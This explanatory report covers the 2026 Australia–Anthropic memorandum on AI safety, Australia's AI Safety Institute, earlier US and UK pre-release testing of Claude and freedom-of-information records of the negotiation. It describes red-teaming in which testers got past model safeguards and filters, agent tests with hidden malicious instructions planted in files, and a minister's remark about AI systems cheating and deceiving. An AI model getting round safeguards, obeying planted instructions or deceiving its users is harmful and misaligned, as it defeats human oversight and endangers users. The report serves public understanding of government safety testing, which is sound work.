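# Joint safety evaluations and risk-information sharing between Anthropic and the Australian government in 2026

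## The Australian bodies involved and what a model evaluation is

On 1 April 2026 the Australian government and the American artificial intelligence company Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding, a written record of what two parties intend to do together. Anthropic announced that it would share its findings on the capabilities and risks of new models with Australia's AI Safety Institute, a small government unit that tests AI, and take part in joint safety and security evaluations. The signed text, *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), is less specific. Its safety clause refers only to "technical exchanges and collaborations", and its closing paragraphs make clear that it is a statement of intent without legal effect.

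Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. The company builds Claude, a family of general-purpose AI models that write text and software and carry out tasks on a computer. Governments want to test models like these because the most capable ones, known as frontier models, could act in ways their developers never intended or help people do serious harm. Without their own tests, officials have to rely on the developer's account of how big the risk is.

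### What an evaluation measures

A model evaluation is a structured test in which testers give a model a set of tasks, record what it does and score the results against a standard they chose beforehand. Many safety evaluations measure dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding a novice through making a pathogen.

Other evaluations test how a model behaves when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. It might cheat on a task it cannot finish, hide a mistake from its user, or exceed the limits of its task. Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, described such behaviour in a July 2026 speech, when he spoke of AI systems "cheating, deceiving, going their own way". He wanted governments to act while it was still confined to the testing lab.

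Safeguards are the protections a developer puts around a model. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and add separate filters that screen inputs and outputs. A safeguard evaluation measures how much effort it takes to get past these protections.

Outside testers depend on the developer for much of what these tests require. Only the developer can give them access to a model before its release. For some tests, the developer must also let them use the model with its filters switched off, or supply a version that was not trained to refuse. Testers need technical information too, such as which safeguards were active during a test and which tools the model can use. They also need enough time, because a team that gets a model three days before launch can run a prepared set of questions but will struggle to invent new attacks, and the developer will struggle to act on anything the team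 finds.

To see how much the type of access matters, suppose a government team has 100 tasks, each requiring a model to find and exploit a flaw in a small piece of software.

- With the access that any customer has, the model refuses 90 of the tasks, attempts ten and solves six.
- The developer then supplies a version without safeguards. It attempts all 100 tasks and solves 55.
- Finally the team goes back to the protected version and spends two weeks looking for wordings that slip past the refusals. With the best of these tricks, the model solves 30.

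The model has the same underlying skill in every run, yet the scores are 6, 55 and 30. The 55 is the best estimate of what the model can do, and it is the score that matters if the safeguards fail or someone steals the model. A casual misuser would get about 6. A patient attacker would get closer to 30, because two weeks of work recovered more than half of the successes the safeguards were meant to prevent. A team with customer access and one afternoon would have reported only the 6, and its readers could easily have mistaken a capable model with decent refusals for a weak one.

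In a joint safety evaluation, the developer and a government body both take part. The developer can explain odd results and fix problems the testers find, but it also usually has a lot of influence over the test conditions. In risk-information sharing, the developer passes on what it has learned itself about a model's capabilities, failures, incidents or safeguards, often in confidence. A developer sees things that no short outside test will catch, such as how a model behaved over months of internal use. However, the government has to trust the developer's choice of what to share, unless it can check some of the information with its own tests.

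The memorandum, including its safety clause, does not mention access before release, model versions without safeguards, technical documentation or minimum testing time. Anthropic used the phrase "early access and technical information sharing" to describe its arrangements with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan, which it said the Australian one mirrors. That is a reason to expect early access for Australia, but it is not an explicit promise.

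### The founding of Australia's AI Safety Institute

Australia signed the Seoul Declaration at an international AI summit in May 2024. In *About us*, Australia's AI Safety Institute describes the declaration as a commitment among countries to advance the science of AI safety. In Ayres' *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*, Charlton told reporters that the government had also committed in Seoul to establish its own institute.

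The government took eighteen months to announce one, and its plans for AI law changed direction in that time. The 2024 federal budget included about A$40 million for AI. InnovationAus, a technology policy news site, reported that A$15.7 million of this was for coordinating policy and regulation while the government finalised the country's first dedicated AI rules. Ed Husic, then the industry minister, proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that the government dropped its plans for a dedicated AI Act after the 2025 election.

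Tim Ayres, the minister for industry and innovation and for science, announced Australia's AI Safety Institute together with Charlton on 25 November 2025. *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* lists its jobs as evaluating emerging AI capabilities, sharing information and advising where legislation might need an update. Charlton argued for a standing body on the grounds that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. He told reporters that any rules written that day would be out of date within six or twelve months. This is a decent argument for having people in government who can test models, but it leaves open how they would get access to a model if no rule requires the developer to provide it.

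Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland called the announcement "an excellent move", but told Information Age that the new body would have to negotiate with AI companies for access and transparency, and that its leader would need credibility in Silicon Valley. Alexander Saeri, an AI governance researcher at the same university and MIT, wanted the body to have a mission statement focused on frontier risks and enough money for the computing power needed to test frontier systems. The opposition's industry spokesman, Alex Hawke, accused the government of dithering and of sending mixed messages, with Husic still publicly backing an AI Act that his colleagues had apparently abandoned.

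The Australian government released the National AI Plan, its general AI strategy, on 2 December 2025. The plan's three goals are to capture the economic opportunities of AI, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. Australia's AI Safety Institute falls under the third goal. The memorandum with Anthropic presents the whole collaboration, including the parts about data centres and start-ups, as a way of advancing the plan's goals.

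Charlton and Ayres, in *National AI Plan*, put the funding for the new body at A$29.9 million. The Australian Government's *Mid-Year Economic and Fiscal Outlook 2025–26* gives a total of A$29.8 million over four years, but its yearly amounts add up to A$29.9 million, so the difference is probably due to rounding. Those amounts are A$3.6 million in 2025–26, A$10.5 million in 2026–27, A$7.8 million in 2027–28 and A$8.0 million in 2028–29, followed by ongoing funding of A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30.

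This is a small budget, averaging about A$7.5 million a year. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, compared it with about A$11 million a year for Singapore's institute and about A$50 million over five years for Canada's. Britain allocated around A$460 million to its UK AI Security Institute in its 2025 spending review, roughly fifteen times Australia's four-year total. Ayres had promised in November that the Australian body would be "funded to do its job properly". AAP's *AI on a budget* reports that he defended it before a Senate committee in June 2026, arguing that it would have features comparable to those of its peers. A small budget can still allow useful testing, especially if the developer provides the model free of charge, but it makes the testers more dependent on that generosity and limits how many specialists they can hire to design their own tests.

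### Its goals and legal position

The published goals of Australia's AI Safety Institute are to analyse and test new AI models and applications, to support regulators and agencies in responding to emerging risks and harms, and to shape safe AI development, deployment and international governance in Australia's interests. The institute also represents Australia in the international testing network, a group of government testing bodies that run joint exercises.

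It is not a regulator. ABC News (2026) reported in May that it would sit inside the industry department instead of operating as a standalone independent regulator. The government had left some room for confusion in its November announcement, where it spoke of giving the body the capability "to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". That sounds a lot like enforcement, and Information Age reported it in roughly those terms.

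The wording was more careful a week later in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the safety chapter of the National AI Plan. There, the new body supports existing regulators with independent advice, and the word "ensure" applies to those regulators. Agencies and regulators remain responsible for AI harms in their own fields, such as privacy, consumer protection and online safety. They are also supposed to report gaps in the law to Australia's AI Safety Institute.

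The same chapter separates "upstream" risks, which come from a model's capabilities and how its developer built and trained it, from "downstream" harms, which affect people once a system is in use. Australian regulators have long experience with downstream harms. For example, a consumer regulator can act against a misleading product whether or not it uses AI. Testing a frontier model for hacking ability before its release is upstream work, where the new body was supposed to add something the existing regulators lacked.

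The announcement, the plan's safety chapter, the budget measure and the body's description of itself do not mention any power to demand a model from a developer, delay a release or impose a fine. The body's access to Claude therefore depends on Anthropic's consent. The government did not announce plans for a regulator backed by penalties until November 2026, according to Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

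### Who does what

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources handles most of the Australian side of the arrangement. Ayres signed the memorandum on its behalf, as the representative of the Commonwealth of Australia. The department hosts Australia's AI Safety Institute and is also responsible for attracting AI investment. It wrote a brief for its ministers before they met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 1 April (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026). The first item under "What we want" was to encourage Anthropic's investment and operations in Australia, in line with the national interest. Safety appeared further down, in a list of areas where the department hoped to turn intent into action.

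The department that wants Anthropic's data centres also houses the people who test Anthropic's models. The published documents contain no sign that one aim has interfered with the other, but the arrangement is awkward, and a standalone body would have been less exposed to such interference.

Australia's AI Safety Institute is the only testing body within the department that the memorandum names. However, the safety clause covers "safety and security institutions", which is broad enough to include the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. The institute lists the directorate as a technical partner, along with CSIRO, the national science agency. Both are likely useful to a small unit that can hardly employ its own experts in every field that a frontier model touches. *About us* does not explain which partner would run which tests, and the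 memorandum names neither partner.

The National AI Centre leads the government's work with industry and the public on adopting AI responsibly, and it turns the technical findings of Australia's AI Safety Institute into practical guidance for businesses. CSIRO hosted the centre until the 2024 budget moved it into the industry department. The memorandum mentions it as a possible partner in supporting start-ups, research and training, but gives it no role in testing models.

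The industry department consulted three other departments on the brief for the April meeting. Home Affairs, which has the clearest connection to safety, leads national security policy on AI. Its work includes international collaboration on AI security and a multi-agency group on synthetic biology and AI. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet advises the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who also attended the meeting. It gained a more direct role in July 2026, when the government placed a new Office of AI there to speed up national standards, as the Australian Labor Party's *AI in Australia's interests* announced. The Department of Finance oversees government spending, and the brief gives no specific reason for consulting it.

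Being consulted on a meeting brief is a much smaller role than taking part in evaluations, and the published version contains no comments from any of the three. The brief suggests how other departments could become more involved. It compares the memorandum to a "head agreement" under which the relevant departments might negotiate more detailed collaborations with Anthropic, and gives AI safety as one of two examples. The list of internal bodies consulted includes Australia's AI Safety Institute and the National AI Centre, but not the Australian Signals Directorate.

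## Earlier government testing of AI models, 2023 to March 2026

Anthropic (2026) likened the Australian arrangement to its American, British and Japanese ones, which differ a lot. American and British government staff had tested Claude models before release since 2024, and they later worked on the company's safeguards with inside information. The Japanese institute agreed to exchange information about evaluation methods, and its published summary of the agreement contains nothing about access to a model.

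### What Anthropic had agreed with Britain, the United States and Japan

Britain began earliest, and its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). In April 2024, the British and American governments signed a memorandum under which their two institutes would develop tests together, exchange staff and share information, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*.

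They used it within months. MeriTalk, a news site about US government technology, reported that the British institute tested the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024, and passed the results to the Americans. How much access the British testers had is uncertain. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that it was probably "maximally shallow", because Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. The argument relies partly on what Anthropic did not say, so it isn't conclusive.

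On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the government's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The parties would also research how to evaluate and reduce risks, and the institute planned to work with its British partner to suggest safety improvements to the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding. Still, the American arrangement is the only one of Anthropic's four, counting Australia's, whose official text or summary promises access before release.

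The British memorandum came later and is vaguer. Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, and Dario Amodei signed it on 13 February 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's (DSIT) *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is mostly about public services, start-ups and economic data. One bullet point commits the two sides to continue their research on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems through Anthropic's existing partnership with the UK AI Security Institute. It does not mention access to models before release. The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding. It allows for separate binding agreements but does not identify any. The government published it on the same day that it gave the institute its present name (DSIT, 2025).

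In practice, the access went far beyond that bullet point. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a year of work in which both institutes received systems at several stages of development. They tested early versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block attempts to get harmful answers out of a model. Anthropic supplied models with full safeguards, partial safeguards and none. It also gave the institutes documents on the safeguards' design and known weaknesses, and direct access to the scores its filters assigned. The teams were in touch daily during critical phases. One attack the testers developed led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because fixing only the flaw it exploited would have left similar ones open.

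This is the company's own account, and the company had an interest in presenting the partnership well. But the account is specific, and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the work with the British institute led to concrete security improvements. Access remained voluntary throughout. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic later withheld a model from British pre-release testing.

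The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, with more emphasis on national security and American leadership in AI, according to BABL AI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Partners with Anthropic and OpenAI*. Anthropic's relations with the rest of the US government then deteriorated. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology on 27 February 2026, and that Amodei confirmed on 5 March that the defence department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

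Those measures concerned the government's use of Claude, and the testing partnership continued despite them. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that a spokesperson described the partnership in May 2026 as ongoing under an updated memorandum. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* also states that the parties had renegotiated the earlier agreements, but does not say when. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic was comparing Australia's arrangement in March with the 2024 American agreement or a newer version.

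Japan's arrangement is the least documented. Its AI Safety Institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on 29 October 2025. The institute's announcement, Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025), says the two sides will exchange information and best practices on how companies can evaluate the capabilities, limits and risks of AI models. They will also keep discussing technological trends and support work on internationally usable benchmarks. Its summary of the memorandum does not mention access to models or legal effect. Anthropic's *Opening our Tokyo office* also describes collaboration on evaluation methods and monitoring trends. Five months after the signing, Japan AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) included two sentences on the memorandum, covering only the signing and its general purpose. The Japanese institute may have received early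 access to Claude, as Anthropic's Australian announcement implies, but neither side has described a test.

The British agreement is worded about as loosely as the Australian one, yet the British institute got very deep access, so the wording of these agreements is a poor guide to what happened under them. Experience and staff numbers probably mattered more. Japan AISI put the British institute's staff at about 200, the American institute's at about 60 and its own at about 30. Anthropic had good reason to let experienced attackers test its safeguards. A new institute has to show that it can offer similar expertise before it can expect the same access.

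### The test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The American and British institutes first jointly evaluated a Claude model, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the autumn of 2024, before Anthropic released it on 22 October. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* summarises the evaluation, and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explain the methods in a long technical report. Few government tests come with this much published detail, though the model is now obsolete.

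Both institutes said they had access for a limited period but did not give its length. They ran separate tests in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. For comparison, they ran many of the same tasks on the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and some on OpenAI's o1-preview. All three were already public. If a new model is no better at hacking than models people have used for months, releasing it probably adds little hacking risk.

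The testers first ran preliminary evaluations on a separate set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for problems that were holding the model back. After fixing the instructions and the test environments, they ran the full evaluations, reviewed the results and wrote their report. Real users have time to learn how to get the most out of a model, so a test without the preliminary round would be more likely to underestimate what those users can do.

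In many tasks the model worked as an agent, using software tools over a series of steps. The testing program sent it the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model wrote out its reasoning and proposed an action, such as a command. The program ran that command on an isolated virtual computer, added the output to the record and prompted the model for the next step. On the American hacking tasks, an attempt failed if the model did not find the answer within 100 messages.

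Most of the hacking tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. A program can score the result. The American team used Cybench, a public collection of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. The British team used 15 public tasks, and also 32 private ones because solutions to public tasks might have been in a model's training data. Experts rated the British tasks by the skill they required. "Apprentice" level, for example, corresponds to one to three years of professional experience.

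US AISI and UK AISI reported these main scores:

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---:|---:|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% |
| 29 hacking tasks at technical non-expert level (UK) | 90% | 82% |
| 14 hacking tasks at apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% |
| Nine machine learning tasks, average score (US) | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering tasks (UK) | 66% | 64% |
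| General reasoning tasks (UK) | 47% | 35% |

The hacking scores are the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. Allowing ten attempts makes a big difference on tasks at the edge of a model's ability. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The measure suits hacking because an attacker can often tell whether an attack worked and try again. Repetition helped little on the American challenges, where the upgraded Claude solved 26.5% on an average single attempt and 32.5% over ten, so it tended to solve a challenge fairly reliably or not at all. None of the models solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

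Several of the gaps in the table are too small to mean much. The difference between 36% and 29% on 14 tasks is a single task, five solved instead of four. On the machine learning tasks, where 0% stood for the starting solution and 100% for the best human result, the American team found no statistically significant improvement over the earlier Claude.

The British team also had experts help the model when it got stuck, to find out how much help it needed. On one network task, the model found all the devices and made a correct plan, but could not carry it out even with help. Recording these steps is more informative than recording only a failure, because a person with some skill might be able to carry out the plan.

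In biology, the American team gave the model multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. It scored below human experts in most categories, but with specialised software it slightly outperformed them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British institute withheld its biology findings.

Both teams got past the model's safeguards. Publicly known methods worked in most of the American tests, and the British team concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. Earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' models.

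US AISI and UK AISI warned readers above all not to treat the results as a judgement on whether the model was safe to release. They had tested for a narrow set of risks in little time, and they expected users to discover better techniques than theirs. They had also tuned their agents to work well with Claude, which made them less likely to miss a dangerous advance but made the comparison with OpenAI's models less fair.

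Anthropic received the initial findings before the release and mentioned the joint testing in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*. The institutes published the results on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release. NIST does not report any changes Anthropic made in response. The institutes repeated the exercise with OpenAI's o1 model and published a second report in December (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

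### Australia and the international testing network

Australia had no part in those tests, but it did test models with other governments. The international testing network first met in November 2024 and had completed three joint exercises by July 2025. Australia contributed to the February 2025 exercise, which Singapore, Japan and Britain led. It tested whether models that seem safe in English also follow safety rules in other languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists the researchers Australia drew on, who came from CSIRO's Data61, the Gradient Institute, Harmony Intelligence, Mileva Security Labs and the University of New South Wales' AI institute.

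Much of Australia's early testing experience was in other organisations because its AI Safety Institute did not exist yet. The institute's partnership with CSIRO should help it draw on some of that experience.

The exercise on AI agents was the largest of the three. Testers from eight countries and the European Commission divided it into two strands (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the one on cyber security. Agents were a natural subject to test after chatbots, because an agent can itself send money or publish a password by mistake.

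In Singapore's strand, two models worked as agents in nine languages. The tasks fell into three groups:

- Some users asked for something plainly harmful, and the agent passed if it refused.
- Other requests were harmless, but a file or tool contained hidden malicious instructions, for example to send private data to a stranger. The agent had to ignore them.
- The remaining tasks were harmless but easy to handle badly. One asked the agent to post some tweets from a file in which one tweet contained a password.

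An agent that refused a harmless request failed the task, so it could not earn a good score by refusing everything. The tools were simulated, which prevented real damage but made the tests less realistic.

Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and people who knew the languages checked the models' judgements. Australia helped validate Singapore's English judgements, translated tasks, reviewed results and added its own measures. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the two judge models disagreed with the human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time, and for most languages they were too lenient. Relying on them alone would therefore have overstated the agents' safety in those languages.

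The agents did poorly, passing about 40% of the tasks in English. In their best languages, the larger model passed about 57% and the smaller one about 35%. The best results on limited groups of tasks were 60% to 70%, compared with about 99% in the earlier exercise on conversation. The models and topics had changed between the two exercises, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the drop suggests that good behaviour in conversation does not carry over reliably to agents.

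Australia had a more hands-on role in the cyber security strand. It ran tests alongside Britain and the European Union's AI Office, using two open models and two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and Intercode. All three started from the same baseline of ten attempts per task and at most 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt, then changed one setting at a time to see its effect. Australian staff also helped read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the agents did.

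Increasing the randomness of the models' output made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, though the testers cautioned that a more capable model might make better use of the extra tokens. The transcripts also showed that the agents had run into bugs in the tests' virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. These tasks could still be solved another way, but the bugs may have made the models look weaker than they were.

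The network put method ahead of scores because earlier exercises had shown that small changes in method could shift results a lot, and agents add more things that can go wrong. If two governments test the same model and get 30% and 45%, they can't tell whether one of them found more of the model's ability or just had fewer broken machines, unless they know that their settings, tools and judges match. The network did not name the models and used small samples, so its scores would have been of little use to anyone choosing or regulating a product. It advised trying out settings on a few tasks beforehand, setting token limits high enough, and checking that every task can be solved.

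### Testing with governments and testing with developers

In the network's exercises, governments worked with one another to improve their methods, and UK AISI mentions no unreleased model or special access from a developer. For the Claude 3.5 Sonnet test, the American and British governments worked with Anthropic, which supplied the model before its release. In later work, Anthropic also supplied unprotected versions and confidential documents.

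Some of the Australian testers' skills transfer directly. In the agent exercise, they dealt with the practical problems of using Cybench, which the American team used on Claude. They had also learned to check transcripts for failures caused by the test itself.

Governments that test models with a developer also have to protect the company's secrets and agree with it on what they may publish, as Britain's missing biology results illustrate. By March 2026 Australia had tested models with other governments, but the published accounts of government testing of Claude before release name only American and British institutes.

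## The negotiation and text of the memorandum, August 2025 to April 2026

In 2026, three departments released documents about the negotiation under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request Australian government records. Two bundles, both from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, contain most of the material on safety. The first (2026) has 43 pages and includes emails and a copy of the memorandum's text. The second, *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), opens with the ministers' brief for the April meeting, followed by emails, an agenda and a brief for the head of the department. Officials blacked out much of both, so the dates of the negotiation are much clearer than its content.

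### From the first meeting to a near-final draft

Charlton met Anthropic in the United States on 11 August 2025. The ministers' brief lists the meeting but not its subject, so it is unclear whether anyone raised a memorandum that day. The government and Anthropic were discussing one by November. In emails that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released from Ayres' office, an adviser wrote to Anthropic on 1 December about a chat on the memorandum "a couple of weeks ago". The adviser attached an advance copy of the National AI Plan, in which the government announced that it would seek collaborative arrangements with leading AI companies. Anthropic was already negotiating the first of these arrangements before the plan was public.

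Drafts also circulated inside the government during 2025. On 3 February 2026 the industry department sent what it called final drafts of its memoranda with AI companies to officials in several other departments, including Home Affairs, Treasury and Finance. It gave them two days to raise "redline objections", according to an email released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2026). The latest changes aligned the drafts with a letter of authority from Prime Minister Albanese, so he had evidently approved the talks by then.

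On 6 February, an adviser in Charlton's office told Anthropic that the government had accepted the company's changes "with only two minor exceptions". She also proposed an extra clause, 5.3, on working with the public service. The released documents do not show Anthropic's changes or the two exceptions. Those details might reveal which side wanted the safety clause to be so loose.

Five days later, the adviser wrote that the text had in-principle support across the government and needed only formal approval. She promised meetings on the role of Australia's AI Safety Institute and "its engagement model". The institute was not yet running, and according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), officials expected it to be operational from April and able to test frontier models in-house by the end of that month.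 The text may be so general partly because a team that could not yet test a frontier model would have struggled to specify what access it needed.

Charlton then met Amodei for an hour in Delhi on 18 February, during an international AI summit. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Meeting with Anthropic* (2026) lists Australia's aims, starting with major investments, then electricity grid costs and copyright, and ending with a commitment from Anthropic to work with Australia on "frontier AI safety and security". A blacked-out passage follows, which may have specified what the commitment should contain. Officials may have wanted more than the draft offered, or just to hear the commitment from Amodei himself.

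### The March drafts and a confidentiality deed

Simon Writer, an acting deputy secretary of the industry department, led the talks in March. He asked Anthropic to discuss how the memorandum could recognise the government's forthcoming expectations of data centre developers, and the two sides spoke on the morning of 12 March. The only item left legible in the officials' notes of the call is a promise to send Anthropic a draft of the expectations.

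The next day, Writer sent an email with the subject "Updated MOU and Confidentiality Deed for further discussion". A deed is a legal document that can bind people even if they receive nothing in return. The memorandum has no legal effect. If both sides signed the deed, it is the only enforceable document known to have come out of these talks, and it restricts what they may disclose.

A release about copyright makes it possible to follow the deed a little further. In it, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) included part of the same email thread, with most of the subject lines blacked out as irrelevant to the request. The times match once the Canberra clock is converted to Californian time. Emails went back and forth on 20 and 24 March. On 25 March, Writer attached three files:

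- a document marked "Anthropic - March 2026 (Final)"
- the same document with tracked changes
- a document marked "(mutual)", with comments from the Commonwealth.

The first is almost certainly the memorandum and the third is probably the deed. In that case, the government was still commenting on the deed a week before the signing, and "mutual" suggests that each side would have to protect the other's information. None of the released documents shows whether anyone signed the deed, what information it covers or whether it applies to test results.

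A developer has good reason to ask for a confidentiality deed before it hands over an unreleased model or a list of known weaknesses in its filters. The deed is therefore one of the better signs that the parties expected to exchange something sensitive. However, they were also discussing data centre investments in the same weeks, and the deed could have been meant for those.

Home Affairs also sent the industry department points on national security for the April meeting and offered them to the prime minister's department on 23 March. The released email does not show what the points were.

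The formal request for approval is in a separate release that opens with the same ministers' brief, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026). Officials asked Ayres to agree to the text by 29 March to allow for signing on 30 March and an announcement on 1 April. They redacted nearly all of their reasoning, including a passage of legal advice. The signing took place two days late, and on 30 March the Treasury (2026) still described the memorandum as under negotiation.

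Ayres signed the memorandum for the Commonwealth and Amodei for Anthropic on 1 April. Albanese and Charlton were due to join them at Parliament House for a twenty-minute meeting. The meeting request from Ayres' office has "No" next to both "Departmental Rep" and "Record of Meeting", so there may be no official minutes of what the prime minister and Amodei said about safety.

### The agenda for a safety discussion

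Officials had also planned a separate conversation about safety. On 24 March, the acting head of the department's AI governance branch proposed themes for an "Anthropic safety meeting" by email, which a colleague forwarded on the afternoon before the signing. Writer told Anthropic in late March that his team was contacting the company's staff to set up meetings on copyright and safety.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources also released an agenda for a "Technical AI Safety Discussion" between the Australian government and Anthropic. It allots one hour, from 4:00 to 5:00:

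- Ten minutes are for introductions and the aim of the discussion.
- Fifteen minutes are for how Anthropic tests and monitors its models. The topics include red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses, other evaluation methods, and monitoring after release. The agenda also refers to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for matching safeguards to a model's capabilities, and to Constitutional AI, a way of training models on a written set of principles.
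- Another fifteen minutes are for reporting and dealings with governments, including "reporting protocols for potential crisis impacting public safety".
- The fourth item also takes fifteen minutes, but the department withheld its title and content on national security grounds.
- The last five minutes are for a summary.

The agenda is undated. The release contains no minutes, list of participants or follow-up email, so it does not prove that the meeting took place. The agenda does show what officials wanted to know, since most of the legible items are requests for Anthropic to explain its own practice. None is a proposal for Australia to test a model. Fifteen minutes would be enough time for a decent overview of red teaming but not to settle the terms of a joint safety evaluation.

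The crisis item is the most interesting because the memorandum contains nothing comparable. If Anthropic discovered that criminals were using Claude to attack Australian hospitals, a reporting protocol would settle whom the company should call, how quickly, and which details it should pass on. No such protocol has appeared in the released documents.

### What the departments withheld

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources redacted everything except the title of a two-page paper called "Anthropic AI MOU – Engagement Architecture". Officials also blacked out every line of the section headed "Next steps for collaboration" in the brief for the head of the department. These two passages would probably answer many questions about how the arrangement was supposed to work.

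Australian law requires agencies to name the exemption they rely on. The OAIC's *Exemptions and conditional exemptions under the Freedom of Information Act 1982*, a guide from the information commissioner's office, explains that some exemptions are conditional. For these, the agency must release the document anyway unless disclosure would, on balance, be contrary to the public interest. The departments cited the following sections of the Act:

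| Section | What it protects | Conditional? | Example from the Anthropic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33(a)(i) and (iii) | National security; international relations | No | Fourth item of the safety agenda |
| 42 | Legal advice | No | Part of the submission to Ayres |
| 45 | Information obtained in confidence | No | Two complete three-page documents |
| 47(1)(b) | Commercially valuable information | No | One complete three-page document |
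| 47C | Internal advice and deliberation | Yes | "Engagement Architecture" and the next steps |
| 47E(d) | The proper working of an agency | Yes | Passages in the Home Affairs email |
| 47F | Personal privacy | Yes | Names and contact details |
| 47G | Business affairs | Yes | Passages about Anthropic in the ministers' brief |

Section 22 also appears on many pages. It is the provision under which an agency releases an edited copy with exempt or irrelevant material removed, and is not itself an exemption.

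Section 45 applies only where disclosure would allow someone outside the Commonwealth to sue for breach of confidence, according to *‘ATT’ and Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry (Freedom of Information)*, a case note by the law firm Sparke Helmore. The two documents withheld under this section probably contain information that Anthropic, or another outside party, gave the government in confidence. That information is as likely to concern investment plans as model safety.

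The "Engagement Architecture" paper falls under section 47C, which suggests it contains the government's internal thinking rather than terms agreed with Anthropic. Its release would also be easier to argue for than the release of the national security material, because the paper is subject to the public interest test.

Officials can disagree about what to redact. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026) includes a copy of the ministers' brief that shows a sentence about Anthropic ranking Australia high among possible data centre locations. The industry department blacked out that sentence in its own copies.

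### The wording of clause 2.1

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the full text of the memorandum on the day of the signing. Clause 2.1 is the only clause about working with government safety bodies. It has no main verb because it is an item in a list, which clause 1.4 introduces by stating that the parties "intend to cooperate and align efforts in the following ways". Each phrase of clause 2.1 is broad enough to allow very different amounts of work.

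- **"Technical exchanges and collaborations".** An exchange could be a phone call between specialists, a confidential report or a shared set of test questions. A collaboration could be a joint safety evaluation, but it could also be a workshop. The clause sets no minimum for either.
- **"with safety and security institutions, including Australia's AI Safety Institute".** The institutions need not be Australian, and the text does not give Australia's AI Safety Institute the lead.
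- **"to promote a shared understanding".** The stated aim is for both sides to learn something. The clause does not say that findings should influence a release decision or lead Anthropic to change its safeguards, as British and American findings had done.
- **"of emerging AI capabilities, opportunities, and risks".** This could mean AI in general. The clause does not refer to Claude or to Anthropic's own test results, and "opportunities" takes it beyond safety.
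- **"relevant to safety and national security".** These words bring in hacking and weapons risks, and with them the interests of Home Affairs and the intelligence agencies. They probably also mean that some results would stay secret.

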